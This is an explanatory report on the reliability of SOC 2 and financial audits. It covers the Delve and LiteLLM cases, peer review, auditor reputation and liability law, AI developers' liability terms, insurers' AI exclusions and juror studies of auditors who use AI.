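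It would be better to compare the cause of the breach with the report. If the auditor wrote that the company kept no permanent passwords in its release system, and the attackers then found some there, either the test was bad or the company changed something afterwards. If the report didn't cover the release system, the breach shows that the scope was too narrow for that risk. A SOC 2 auditor looks at how a company manages its suppliers, but a company could have a sensible process for vetting them and still forget to lock one scanner to a specific version.

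LiteLLM's later history is a reason not to blame the auditor too quickly. On 8 September, LiteLLM announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that the new audit was complete. The announcement mentions Vanta and "an independent auditor" but doesn't name the auditor or give the period the audit covered. On 21 October, attackers published another malicious version of the tool. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in the about two hours it was online.

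The cause was an ordinary mistake. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing a master key to one of its internal tools. It removed the file but didn't cancel the key, and an attacker used the key in October. Martin (2026) reports this in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, based on the company's own analysis. If the audit covered May and the months after it, the key was still valid while the auditor was testing. Even then, the auditor could easily have missed it, because a test of whether staff cancel exposed keys would normally use a sample of recorded incidents, and this one might have been recorded as solved.

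The March breach does not prove that Delve's audit was fake, any more than the October breach proves that the new auditor's was. The case against Delve is based on the leaked reports, and it would be just as strong if no customer had ever had a breach.

In November, after the October attack, LiteLLM announced that Trail of Bits, a firm that looks for security flaws in software, had helped to strengthen its code (LiteLLM blog archive, 2026). Finding flaws that the company can then repair may do more to prevent the next attack than another SOC 2 report would, although it doesn't give customers an opinion on the company's controls as a whole.

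### What the AICPA did

People in the profession knew about copied reports before DeepDelver published anything. In Journal of Accountancy's February feature, Terry O'Brien, a director at the security audit firm Schellman, said of some firms that "you can compare any five of their reports" and find them the same except for the client's logo. Jeff Cook, who also sits on the SOC 2 working group, said people should report firms to state boards for not following the standards.

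The feature also advised companies to ask about an audit firm's size, sampling and peer review results before hiring it, and to be suspicious of an unusually fast or cheap offer. This is sensible advice for a company that wants a good audit, but a company that wants a cheap report to close a sale could use the same list to find one.

According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), the AICPA warned peer reviewers in May that opening one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A reviewer should also find out how the firm uses outside platforms and whether its deadlines are realistic. If the answers suggest a higher risk, the reviewer may take several engagements, "often about five", from different partners and compare them with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are a sign that the firm didn't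 follow the standards. The firm may then get a bad peer review report and may have to change its procedures or let an outsider check its finished work.

The AICPA also planned to start contacting the leaders of upcoming reviews on 1 June, so they would have the guidance before choosing which files to open. It is keeping SOC 2 practices under "enhanced oversight", in which a specialist re-examines an engagement after a peer reviewer and decides whether the reviewer's conclusion was right.

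Comparing a firm's reports is clearly better than reading one, since a copied report can look good on its own. Five reports are enough if the firm copies everything, but they are less useful if it copies only some. If half are copies, a reviewer who picks five at random has about an 81% chance of getting at least two copies to compare. If a tenth are copies, the chance is about 8%.

A peer reviewer has little reason to stop at five. DeepDelver's group used simple text searches on 494 reports, and a reviewer with access to a firm's files could do the same for every report the firm has signed. An AI system could also look for conclusions that don't fit the control, like the one about insurance.

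But the same technology could soon make copying much harder to find. A language model can word every report differently, choose believable sample sizes and invent an occasional departing customer. If the auditors tested nothing, comparing the reports wouldn't reveal it. The reviewer would have to go back to the evidence and repeat some of the tests, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat, but the May guidance doesn't call for this.

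The new measures also depend on when a firm's next peer review is due. A firm that passed in early 2026 may not face another until 2029. And peer review covers only accounting firms, so it doesn't cover a platform that writes the conclusions but isn't one.

Critics say people ignored the warnings for too long. DeepDelver accuses Delve of brushing off its own clients and calls on the SEC to pay attention. WeMoral mentions a security chief who said the low prices had bothered him for months before the leak, and points out that no Delve employee has come forward by name. The evidence that Delve deflected complaints is fairly detailed, but it comes from one side. It is less clear whether anyone complained to a state board or the AICPA before the leak. If nobody did, the boards can hardly be blamed for not acting. Still, a leak and a group of annoyed customers exposed the reports after licensing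 and peer review had not.

### Whether the signature was worth anything

The case can be read as showing why companies need real outside audits. LiteLLM and Context AI could have accepted Delve's offer of a free re-audit, but both went elsewhere, presumably at some cost, and stressed that their new auditors were independent. Both also chose another compliance platform, so they were still willing to let software collect the evidence. However, after the March headlines, any company would have wanted to distance itself from Delve, whatever it thought of audits.

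A less flattering reading is that the signatures had never been worth much. Hundreds of companies had these reports to show to customers, many of them large. A customer with a single report couldn't have known that others had the same text, but it could have noticed the missing verb or the odd conclusion about insurance. If any did, the reports still circulated. DeepDelver says that quite a few large companies never looked at the report and "just tick some internal box". For them, a licensed firm's signature was enough, even with no audit behind it. A report written by an AI would have served them equally well if someone with a licence had signed it.

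Other customers of DeepDelver's employer didn't accept the SOC 2 report as sufficient proof and asked for the penetration test and the latest risk assessment. The company couldn't produce honest ones, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. These customers took security more seriously than the others, and they too put little weight on the signature. They wanted to see the evidence, and a well-run AI auditor could provide much of it.

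The case gives some support to both readings, but I would be wary of generalizing from it to the whole market. It concerns one platform, and the customers who treated the SOC 2 report as a formality may have been buying software that posed little risk to them.

Customers who store payroll data with a supplier have more reason to read the report. The retail chain could learn a lot in an hour by checking whether the auditor's tests could have come from any other company's report.

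## Why a firm with a reputation to lose is believed

The retail chain may never learn how carefully an auditor worked, but it can ask what the auditor would lose if it were caught signing a false report. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, argued that an auditor with many clients has more to lose than one with few, and so has less reason to change its opinion to suit any one of them.

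*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) explains DeAngelo's reasoning. An auditor spends the first year learning a new client's books, and the work gets cheaper after that. Competing firms therefore bid below cost to win the client and earn the money back later. An auditor that loses the client also loses those later profits, which gives the client some power over the auditor. But an auditor that gives in to one client and gets caught may lose the profits from all its other clients too. DeAngelo compared these profits to a "collateral bond", a deposit that the auditor forfeits if it cheats.

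An auditor that cares only about money will then stay honest if

*g* < *p* · *L*

where *g* is its gain from a false opinion, *p* is the chance of exposure and *L* is the future profit it would lose.

A large firm can have much more to lose by signing a false opinion than a small one, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an established firm earns $10 million a year. If it discounts future income at 10% a year, that income is worth $100 million today. If a false opinion has a 30% chance of being exposed, and exposure would drive away half the firm's clients, the firm expects to lose $15 million by signing. Under the same assumptions, a newcomer that earns $200,000 a year has future income worth $2 million and expects to lose $300,000. If a dishonest client offers business worth $1 million, the established firm should refuse, but the newcomer would gain by accepting.

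Often, though, the auditor gains nothing from giving in except keeping the client. Under the same assumptions, giving in is then profitable only if that client brings in more than 15% of the firm's profit. For this kind of temptation, the number of clients therefore matters more than the size of the firm. A newcomer with fifty equal clients gets only 2% of its profit from each, so it has good reason to stay honest. If it had four equal clients, each would bring in 25%, and giving in would be profitable.

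The 30% chance of exposure may be too high. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) found that the SEC charged the auditor in 93 of 533 cases (17%) where a company had misrepresented its accounts, and that it was less likely to charge the largest firms. The 17% could understate the risk to an auditor at fault, because some auditors in the 533 cases were not at fault and an auditor can lose clients without being charged. It could also overstate the risk, because the study covered only cases that had already come to light. At 17%, the established firm's expected loss falls to $8.5 million.

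Simunic and Stein doubted the theory because nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall much after the first year, and because they found the link between an auditor's stake and its chance of discovering a problem "very vague". A firm with a lot to lose has a reason to pay for better checking but may still be bad at it.

The person who decides may also have different interests from the firm's. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter*, studied 6,747 American companies and the 499 local offices that audited them. The largest client of each of the five biggest firms accounted for less than 0.2% of the firm's audited sales, but an average client accounted for about 8% of its local office's. Yet offices were stricter with their larger clients. Among companies in financial difficulty, the larger clients were more likely to get a warning that they might not survive the year. Francis sent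 the paper to the SEC in September 2000 as evidence against a proposed ban on selling consulting to audit clients. The energy company Enron collapsed just over a year later, and its auditor collapsed soon after.

### Arthur Andersen's other clients

Arthur Andersen, one of the five biggest accounting firms, had audited Enron from its Houston office. On 10 January 2002, Andersen admitted that its staff had destroyed documents from the audit. If investors value an auditor's reputation, they should then have trusted the accounts of Andersen's other clients less, and those companies' shares should have fallen.

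The shares did fall over the three days that Chaney and Philipich (2002) measured in *Shredded Reputation*, and they fell further for clients of the Houston office. The average loss was $37.1 million per company, or more than $10 billion across 284 clients.

Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, found that two other factors explained the extra losses among Andersen's clients, including those in Houston. Oil prices fell sharply at the same time, and Andersen's clients were in different industries from those of its large competitors. They also found little sign that investors cared about the auditor's name around two other Enron-related events. This is a serious problem for the earlier result, because three days of share prices can't easily separate the effect of a scandal from that of an oil shock.

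Other evidence from Andersen is also hard to interpret. Krishnamurthy and colleagues, in *Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment*, found that clients' shares fell on news of the firm's criminal indictment in March 2002. A study cited in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation* (Skinner and Srinivasan, 2012) found that 95% of the companies that left Andersen after the Enron scandal left after the indictment. By then they had to worry that Andersen would soon cease to exist, whatever they thought of its work.

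Andersen's collapse shows that an audit firm can lose everything, but also that this risk doesn't always prevent failed audits. Andersen had already paid to settle lawsuits over three other failed audits, and had begun losing clients, before Enron's problems came to light.

### A scandal in a country with few lawsuits

Investors may also prefer a large auditor because it has money they can sue for. Skinner and Srinivasan therefore studied Japan, where people rarely sued auditors. ChuoAoyama, PwC's Japanese affiliate, had audited the cosmetics company Kanebo, which overstated its income by about $1.9 billion over five years. Three of the firm's auditors were complicit. In May 2006, the regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend its audit business for two months.

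The firm's listed clients fell from 469 to 362 that year. Almost 24% changed auditors, compared with about 1% in a typical year at the other large firms. Larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave. The partners who signed the departing clients' next reports were all new to them, so the clients weren't just following their old audit team to another firm.

This is better evidence for reputation than Andersen's share prices are, but the clients were slow to react. Prosecutors searched ChuoAoyama's offices in July 2005, but the firm had lost almost no clients by the following March. Companies left only after the regulator acted, and the suspension made leaving easier because many had to find a temporary auditor anyway. Even then, only a quarter of the clients left. If the established firm in the example lost the same share, its expected loss would be $7.5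 million instead of $15 million.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Moody's and Standard & Poor's had been rating bonds for about a century when they began to rate large numbers of securities backed by risky mortgages. Investors bought these securities largely because many of them carried the top rating, AAA. A Senate subcommittee later investigated the two agencies, and its chairman reported in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that 93% of the AAA-rated subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007 had since fallen to junk status.

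Rating agencies earned a lot from lenient ratings. Between 2002 and 2007, the three biggest agencies doubled their combined revenue to more than $6 billion a year, mostly by rating complex products. One S&P analyst complained that the agency had to "massage" its numbers "to preserve market share". A witness recalled a banker answering a question about a deal with "IBG-YBG", short for "I'll be gone, you'll be gone". The people closing the deals would already have their money by the time someone else bore the loss of reputation.

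A good reputation can make cheating more profitable for a rating agency, because buyers believe its false ratings. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) shows this in a formal model. Reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If rating those products becomes a major source of income and the agency's reputation is good enough, it always inflates the ratings.

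Hunt (2009), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the "Worldwide Credit Crisis"*, adds that an agency has no reputation to lose when it rates a type of product it has never rated before. Failure there might damage its reputation in other markets, but if the new market is big enough, the agency will take that risk.

A firm has less to fear from a scandal when its customers can't easily replace it. The rating agencies lost few customers. According to Carrier Management (2013), the larger agencies issued 98.8% of all ratings at the end of 2007 and still issued 96.5% five years later. Many regulations relied on their ratings, so investors and borrowers couldn't easily stop using them. EY is also still one of the four largest accounting firms after the Wirecard scandal.

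### How much a certifier chooses to reveal

A certifier can also be honest and still tell buyers very little. In *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, Lizzeri (1999) found that, in the class of markets he studied, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. It can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose three software companies sell products worth $20,000, $60,000 and $100,000. Buyers can't tell the products apart, pay what they expect a product to be worth, and assume that any product without a certificate is the worst one. If the certifier publishes the exact values, it can earn $80,000 either by charging $40,000 per certificate and selling to the two better companies, or by charging $80,000 and selling only to the best.

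If the certifier gives all three the same certificate instead, a certified product is worth $60,000 on average. Each company will then pay up to $40,000 to avoid looking like the worst, and the certifier earns $120,000. Buyers learn nothing, and each company keeps $20,000. Without a certifier, each could have sold its product for $60,000. The certifier would still turn away a product that harmed its buyers, because including it would lower the average.

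*Opacity and honest certification* (2013) points out that when all certificates are the same, nobody has a reason to bribe the certifier for a better one. But if quality takes effort, companies will make that effort only if the certificate reveals something about quality.

The model fits audits only loosely, because professional standards largely fix the form of an audit opinion and audit firms have competitors. Lizzeri found that competition can lead certifiers to reveal everything, but DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, as they usually do with audits. An AI audit firm could cheaply publish how every control performed. Some customers would welcome that, but a software company with mediocre controls would rather buy a clean opinion that looks like everyone else's.

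### What an AI developer would have at stake

Mathis and colleagues expect reputation to keep a firm honest when it has plenty of other income to protect, as a large AI developer that signed audit reports would. Some evidence suggests that a scandal can severely damage a firm's business. In research described by the University of Washington, companies caught committing fraud lost an average of $60.8 million in stock value. Legal costs explained only 5.5% of the drop, and lost sales or higher costs explained the rest.

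It is less clear whether a bad audit would hurt the developer's other sales. Someone who uses a chatbot to write emails may not care that its developer missed a misstatement in a retailer's accounts. *Global Audit Firm Networks and Their Reputation Risk* reports that ChuoAoyama's failure lowered the share prices of PwC's American clients, so damage can spread through a shared name. But PwC was selling the same service in both countries. An AI developer new to auditing would be closer to Hunt's rating agency, which has a famous name but no record in the new product.

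### Track records and bonds

A new AI audit firm would have neither the name nor the other income, so it would need another way to show it can be trusted, such as publishing how often its past opinions turned out to be right. In *The State of Audit Quality Perspectives and Empirical Evidence*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked 17 members of audit committees, the directors who supervise a company's audit, to choose between pairs of audit teams. Past accuracy explained their choices better than most other features, such as the partner's experience or regulatory record. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but buyers would probably use such a record if they had one.

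A short record is weak evidence, however. In the earlier example, one auditor catches 90% of misstated accounts and the other catches 50%. If only a third of the misstatements they miss are ever discovered, the better auditor has an 84% chance of a spotless record after 100 clean opinions, and the worse one has a 42% chance. A spotless record therefore only doubles the odds that the firm is the better of the two. An AI firm could quickly issue 1,000 opinions, enough to distinguish the two well, but failures can take years to be discovered, and by then the firm may have replaced the model that produced those opinions.

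Somebody also has to compare the opinions with what happened. The rating agency KBRA (2026) reports that more than 99.3% of the securities it first rated AAA kept that rating over a year. The ratings were stable, but a rating can also stay the same because nobody has re-examined it.

The firm could instead post a financial bond, which it would forfeit if an opinion proved false. Hunt proposes something similar for new financial products, under which a rating agency would hand back its profits on ratings that proved to be low-quality, unless it had disclosed this at the time. Many false audit opinions are never discovered, so making auditors hand back the profit isn't enough to deter them. With a 30% chance of exposure, an auditor that gained $1 million from a false opinion would return only $300,000 on average.

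A bond of $3.4 million would deter the newcomer from taking that $1 million gain, because it would expect to lose slightly more than it gained. But if tying up the money costs 6% a year, the bond would cost about $204,000 a year, which is more than the newcomer's yearly profit. A firm with rich investors could afford it. The bond would also have to grow with the number of clients, since a firm that sold ten false opinions at once could lose only one deposit. Somebody independent would have to decide whether an opinion was false, a question that also comes up when investors sue for damages.

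AI could weaken established firms' reasons for honesty too. These firms have future profits at stake, and they would have less to lose if cheap AI audits pushed fees down towards cost. *Contagious deregulation* describes what happened when the United States stopped requiring audits of some smaller government grants. The affected auditors lost between one and two clients each on average, and they then issued fewer negative reports on the larger grants that still needed audits. The researchers attribute this to auditors competing for the remaining clients by being lenient. With AI audits, customers would pay lower fees but might have less reason to believe the reports.

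### Starting again under a new name

A small firm can limit its losses by closing and reopening under a new name. If the newcomer's founders could win back the same amount of business within a year, exposure would cost them only one year's profit, and their expected loss from a false opinion would drop from $300,000 to $60,000.

PwC renamed most of ChuoAoyama as Misuzu and moved some clients to a new firm, Aarata, but another client's accounting scandal put Misuzu out of business within a year. Many of Misuzu's clients then moved to other firms along with the partners who had signed their reports. Anyone could trace these moves because Japanese partners sign audit reports in their own names.

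An AI audit firm could disclose its owners and the exact model it uses, so that customers would recognise them under a new brand. A bond also helps, provided an outsider holds the money for several years after the last audit, even if the firm no longer exists.

### One error in thousands of reports

An AI audit firm might sign 5,000 reports using one model and then discover that the model misreads a certain kind of contract, so 100 of the reports are wrong. The firm would have to decide whether to tell anyone.

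Suppose the firm has $100 million of future profit at stake and discovers an error that made 100 of its reports wrong. It loses half of that if it admits the error, and all of it if it keeps quiet and somebody finds out. If each wrong report has an independent 1% chance of coming to light, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Silence then costs $63 million on average, more than the $50 million lost by confessing, so the firm should confess. But if only 20 reports are wrong, the chance is 18% and silence costs $18 million on average, so the reputation that was supposed to keep the firm honest gives it a reason to hide the error.

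S&P faced a similar choice. According to Levin, S&P had a revised model for one kind of complex security in 2005 but held it back for more than a year, partly because using it would have meant downgrading existing ratings. In July 2006 S&P made its mortgage model stricter but chose not to retest the securities it had already rated. On 30 January 2008 it downgraded more than 8,000 securities.

S&P later adopted a rule requiring it to retest rated securities within a year of changing a model. An AI audit firm could do this much faster, since it can rerun old audits with little work if it has kept the evidence. Customers could require a rerun after every model change and have the results sent to someone outside the firm, so that the firm can't hide an embarrassing result.

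## Who pays when an audit opinion is wrong

A firm that signs a false opinion may lose clients, but that doesn't repay the bank that relied on the opinion. By the time the truth comes out, the borrower has often failed, and its auditor may be the only party left with money. The insurance view of auditing therefore treats part of the audit fee as a kind of insurance premium. The accounting researchers Ghosh and Liu call the auditor a "solvent indemnifier" for outsiders who lose money because of misrepresented accounts. They note that researchers have studied this role much less than the value of having the auditor check the accounts.

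### Share prices when an auditor may be unable to pay

When an audit firm goes bankrupt, its past audits are unaffected, but investors lose most of their chance of collecting damages from it. *The Insurance Hypothesis and Market Prices* (Menon and Williams, 1994) used this difference to study share prices at clients of Laventhol & Horwath, one of the largest American accounting firms, which filed for bankruptcy in November 1990 while facing many lawsuits. The clients' shares fell on the news, and fell further at companies that had recently gone public, whose shareholders have the strongest legal claims against an auditor.

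Lost insurance is only one possible reason for the fall. Lawsuits over the firm's audits had helped to ruin it, so the bankruptcy may also have made investors doubt the accounts it had approved. The clients also had to find and pay a new auditor, some just before their financial year ended. All of them got the news at the same time, so another event that week could have distorted the result, as with Arthur Andersen's clients.

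KPMG's troubles a decade later allowed a somewhat cleaner test. The US Department of Justice began investigating the firm in 2002 over tax shelters it had sold, and news reports suggested that it might face criminal charges and collapse as Andersen had. KPMG settled in August 2005. *The Insurance Hypothesis* (Brown and colleagues, 2013) found that the shares of KPMG's audit clients fell when charges looked more likely and rose on reports of a settlement. Because the case concerned tax advice, it gave investors little information about the quality of KPMG's audits. The results still don't fully rule out that investors were worried about the audits or about the cost of changing auditors.

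The movements seemed to come from clients that were in financial distress or likely to be sued, for which insurance should matter. Suppose 0.5% of clean opinions are wrong, as with the better auditor in the earlier example. If shareholders lose 30% of their investment when a misstatement comes out and recover 10% of that loss from the auditor, the right to sue is worth 0.015% of the share price. At a struggling company, the chance that a clean opinion is wrong might be 10%, the loss 80% and the portion recovered 15%, which makes the right worth 1.2%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that shareholders in a healthy company get very little insurance from its audit.

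Changes in state law also suggest that clients pay auditors for better checking, and not mainly for insurance. Under the "audit interference rule", an auditor sued by its client can blame the client's own carelessness only if that carelessness interfered with the audit. Some American states rejected the rule between 2000 and 2015, which shifted legal risk from auditors towards clients. Park and colleagues, in *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality*, found that the affected clients then paid higher audit fees and were less likely to restate their accounts. If clients had mainly been buying insurance, fees should have fallen, because auditors were now providing less of it.

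### Who can sue the auditor

The law gives the strongest protection to people who buy shares in a public offering. Under section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, they can sue the auditor if the audited accounts in the offering documents contained a material misstatement. They generally don't have to prove that they read the accounts or that the auditor was careless. To avoid liability, the auditor has to prove that it investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the accounts. Damages can't exceed the offering price, and nobody can sue more than three years after the offering.

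Investors who buy shares later on the stock exchange usually have a harder case to prove. Unless they can trace their shares to the offering, they have to show that the auditor misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Lenders' claims against auditors depend mostly on rules that judges have developed. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), an auditor had certified a rubber importer's balance sheet and supplied 32 copies for the importer to show to lenders and others. The balance sheet showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the importer was insolvent. Ultramares, which had lent the importer money relying on the certificate, sued the auditor. New York's highest court held that Ultramares could not claim for negligence because it had no contract with the auditor. Judge Benjamin Cardozo warned against "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". The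 court did allow a claim for fraud, and added that an audit could be so flimsy that a jury might infer the auditor never believed its own opinion.

Many American states have since loosened the rule. A lender can often sue for negligence if the auditor knew that this lender, or a small group it belonged to, would rely on the accounts.

English law also limits who can hold an auditor liable. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the company Caparo had bought shares in Fidelity, an electronics manufacturer, and then taken it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a profit of £1.3 million, but according to Caparo it had really lost more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditor owed Caparo no duty of care, even though Caparo was already a shareholder when it bought most of its shares. The Lords reasoned that the yearly audit exists to help shareholders as a body supervise the managers,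 not to help anyone decide whether to buy shares.

The bank that lends to the shift-planning company is better placed than Caparo if the company told its auditors which loan the accounts were for. It could strengthen its position by asking the auditors to acknowledge in writing that the bank will rely on their report.

The retail chain would probably struggle to recover anything from the firm that signed the SOC 2 report. The chain may be one of the readers the firm had in mind, but if hackers steal the chain's employees' bank details, it has to show that a careful audit would have prevented the theft. Suing the software company for breach of contract would be simpler, though a company with thirty employees may not be able to pay.

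### Contracts, caps and the standard of care

An auditor doesn't have to pay just because the accounts were wrong. Outside section 11, whoever sues normally has to prove that the auditor fell short of what a competent auditor would have done, and an auditor who followed the professional standards has a good defence. The bank that relied on the better auditor in the earlier example could therefore lose its money in one of the five missed cases and have no claim. An ordinary insurance policy would pay whether or not the auditor was at fault.

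Auditors also limit their liability by contract. The firm and the company sign an engagement letter, which sets out the work and may cap what the firm will pay. If a public company agrees to protect its auditor from the cost of the auditor's own negligence, the SEC no longer treats the auditor as independent, but private companies have more freedom to accept such terms. In many UK audit reports, the auditor disclaims responsibility to anyone except the company and its shareholders as a body. Auditors adopted this wording after a Scottish court let a bank pursue a claim against an auditor that had not disclaimed responsibility to it.

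Some countries set the cap on an auditor's liability by law. When EY was auditing Wirecard, German law capped what a negligent auditor could owe a listed client at €4 million per audit. The money missing from Wirecard came to €1.9 billion, 475 times that cap. Germany has since raised the cap to €16 million for listed companies and removed it for gross negligence.

Even so, auditors sometimes pay very large sums. In 2018, an American judge ordered PwC to pay $625 million for negligent audits of Colonial Bank, which had failed after a fraud by one of its mortgage customers. PwC settled for $335 million the next year. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation brought the case, and it could sue as PwC's client because it had taken over the failed bank. An outside lender with the same evidence would have had to satisfy the rules that grew out of *Ultramares*.

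### What AI developers accept

The companies that make AI models accept far less liability. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks online terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's commercial terms that limits liability, with some exceptions, to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The clause also excludes indirect losses such as lost profits. Google's limit for its Gemini API is also twelve months' payments, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's general terms of use set the limit at twelve months' payments or $100, whichever is greater, though business customers sign a separate agreement.

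Suppose a new audit firm uses such a model to run 1,000 audits a year, each with 45 workpapers. At $8 per workpaper, the highest cost in the FinancialAuditBench test described earlier, the firm pays the developer $360,000 a year. If the model misreads a common type of contract and lenders lose $20 million, the developer would owe the firm at most $360,000, or 1.8% of the loss. It would probably owe the lenders nothing under its agreement with the firm, because they aren't parties to it.

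Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software contracts that incorporate Anthropic's terms. In it, the customer acknowledges that factual statements in the AI's output "should not be relied upon without independently checking their accuracy". This is sensible advice, but a bank asks a company for audited accounts because it can't check the figures itself.

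OpenAI accepts one kind of liability for its models' output. Its *Service terms* (2026) commit it, with exceptions, to protecting business users of its programming interface against claims that the output infringes someone's intellectual property. So a developer can choose to take on such risks, but accepting liability for audit opinions would cost much more and would raise the cost of a workpaper above $8.

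The firm that signs an audit report can't pass its legal duties on to the developer of an AI model it used, although accounting firms use liability caps, which are also common in software contracts. A lender can sue the firm whether a junior employee or an AI made the mistake. A firm built entirely on AI could therefore offer the same protection as an established one if it had enough money or insurance.

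### Deloitte's refund in Australia

A client may recover only part of its fee when a firm's AI makes mistakes, as happened with a government report in Australia. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm reviewed a computer system that penalises welfare recipients for missing appointments and other obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited publications that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October, the government published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000. The department that commissioned the review said that the report's substance and recommendations hadn't changed.

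In *The $290,000 proof that AI cannot audit itself*, Germer (2026) treats failures like this as a warning about AI in auditing. The $290,000 is roughly the value of the whole contract in US dollars, so the refund was smaller. The review wasn't a financial audit, and the known errors were in its sources, so the case is fairly weak evidence about whether AI can find errors in a ledger.

The Deloitte case is more useful as evidence about accountability. The department could complain to a known firm, which corrected the report and refunded part of its fee. If officials had asked the model themselves, they could at best have recovered what they had paid to use it. But the government was the client and a large regular customer, which gave it more influence over Deloitte than most readers have. A welfare recipient or a member of parliament who had relied on the invented sources could not get a refund,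 because they had not paid for the report.

### Insurers' exclusions and the new AI policies

If an audit firm uses AI and a lender sues over the resulting mistakes, the firm's insurance may not cover them. Most older policies don't mention AI. Rosanes (2026) reports in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* that this could lead to disputes between insurers and customers over several kinds of policy, including errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professionals' mistakes.

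Some insurers now exclude AI from their policies. The insurance data company Verisk introduced standard exclusions for generative AI that any American insurer can add to its general liability policies from January 2026. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that US regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms that insurers have filed. An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley should worry accountants most, because it applies to errors-and-omissions policies. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and judged that Berkley's wording excluded 39 of the threats.

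AI exclusions were still spreading through general and professional liability policies in November, and most customers hadn't checked their cover, according to Lucas (2026) in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*. Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to sell insurers evidence for pricing AI risks, says in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026) that many companies have lost cover for AI without replacing it. Some British insurers have instead begun to write AI explicitly into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

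The exclusions probably hurt small and new audit firms most. The largest firms have long covered much of their liability through insurance companies they own, partly because outside insurers offered too little coverage. These firms can decide for themselves whether to cover AI.

A few insurers now sell policies for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy in April 2025 and raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. Leung and colleagues took these details from insurers' public statements, so they don't show which claims the insurers would pay. Trout and colleagues describe such policies as expensive, hard to get and often narrow.

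AIUC ties its insurance cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1. The standard requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether source documents support an answer. To be certified, an AI agent must also reach set scores in tests that an outside party repeats every quarter. AIUC revises the standard every quarter too. Trout and colleagues contrast this with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, which sets no scores and takes years to revise. Three of them, including the lead author, disclose that they work for AIUC. Frequent testing makes sense for products that change every few months. But AIUC-1 is a general standard for AI agents, so a bank couldn't learn from a certificate what share of misstated accounts an AI auditor catches.

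Shared models are harder to insure. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that companies use through programming interfaces, so one flaw could cause losses for thousands of customers at once. Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers this risk across many insured companies. Trout and colleagues suggest that, for now, insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, including its hallucinations. An AI audit firm with such a policy would have no cover if the model misread a client's contracts, which may be the firm's biggest risk. Without good logs, it could also be impossible to tell whether the model or the firm's instructions caused the error.

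Even a policy without that exclusion might pay less than the firm expects. If one flaw makes 100 reports wrong, the insurer may treat all the resulting claims as one. With a limit of $5 million per claim, the policy would then pay at most $5 million in total, or an average of $50,000 per report.

### How jurors judge auditors who use AI

How much an injured lender can recover also depends on how a jury sees the auditor's use of AI. Lowe, Reckers and Whitecotton (2002) gave actual jurors a hypothetical lawsuit over a failed audit. The study varied how reliable a computerised decision aid was and whether the auditor had followed its recommendation, overridden it or worked without the aid. When the aid was highly reliable, jurors put less blame on an auditor who had followed it, even though its recommendation was wrong, and they blamed an auditor who had overridden it more than one who had never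 used it. When the aid was unreliable, whether the auditor had used or followed it made almost no difference to how much jurors blamed the auditor.

These reactions are understandable, but they give auditors a bad incentive. Suppose a usually reliable AI auditor finds nothing wrong with a customer's contract, but the partner is vaguely suspicious of it. Investigating further is safe if the partner reaches the right conclusion. But if the partner rejects the AI's answer and is wrong, the log will be evidence that the firm ignored a reliable system. Accepting the AI's answer is therefore safer in court, even when pursuing the suspicion would have improved the audit.

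More recent experiments have tested AI directly, and the results seem to conflict. Libby and Witz (2024), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the effect of independence conflicts*, ran two experiments that varied whether a person or an AI had carried out the audit procedures and whether the firm had been careful to appear independent of its client. An apparent conflict of interest raised jurors' judgments of the firm's liability less when an AI had done the work, because jurors continued to see the auditor as objective.

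Other researchers found that jurors judged auditors more harshly when AI was involved. In *Audit Data Analytics and Jurors' Assessment of Auditor Negligence*, Olvera, Kipp and colleagues (2020) varied whether an AI or the audit team chose which software-flagged items to examine. Jurors judged the auditors more negligent when the AI had chosen, and most negligent when the profession had no standard for such tools. In another experiment, *The Effects of the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Task Complexity*, jurors trusted the audit approach less when an AI had performed a procedure, and were more likely to find the auditors negligent, especially if the procedure was complex.

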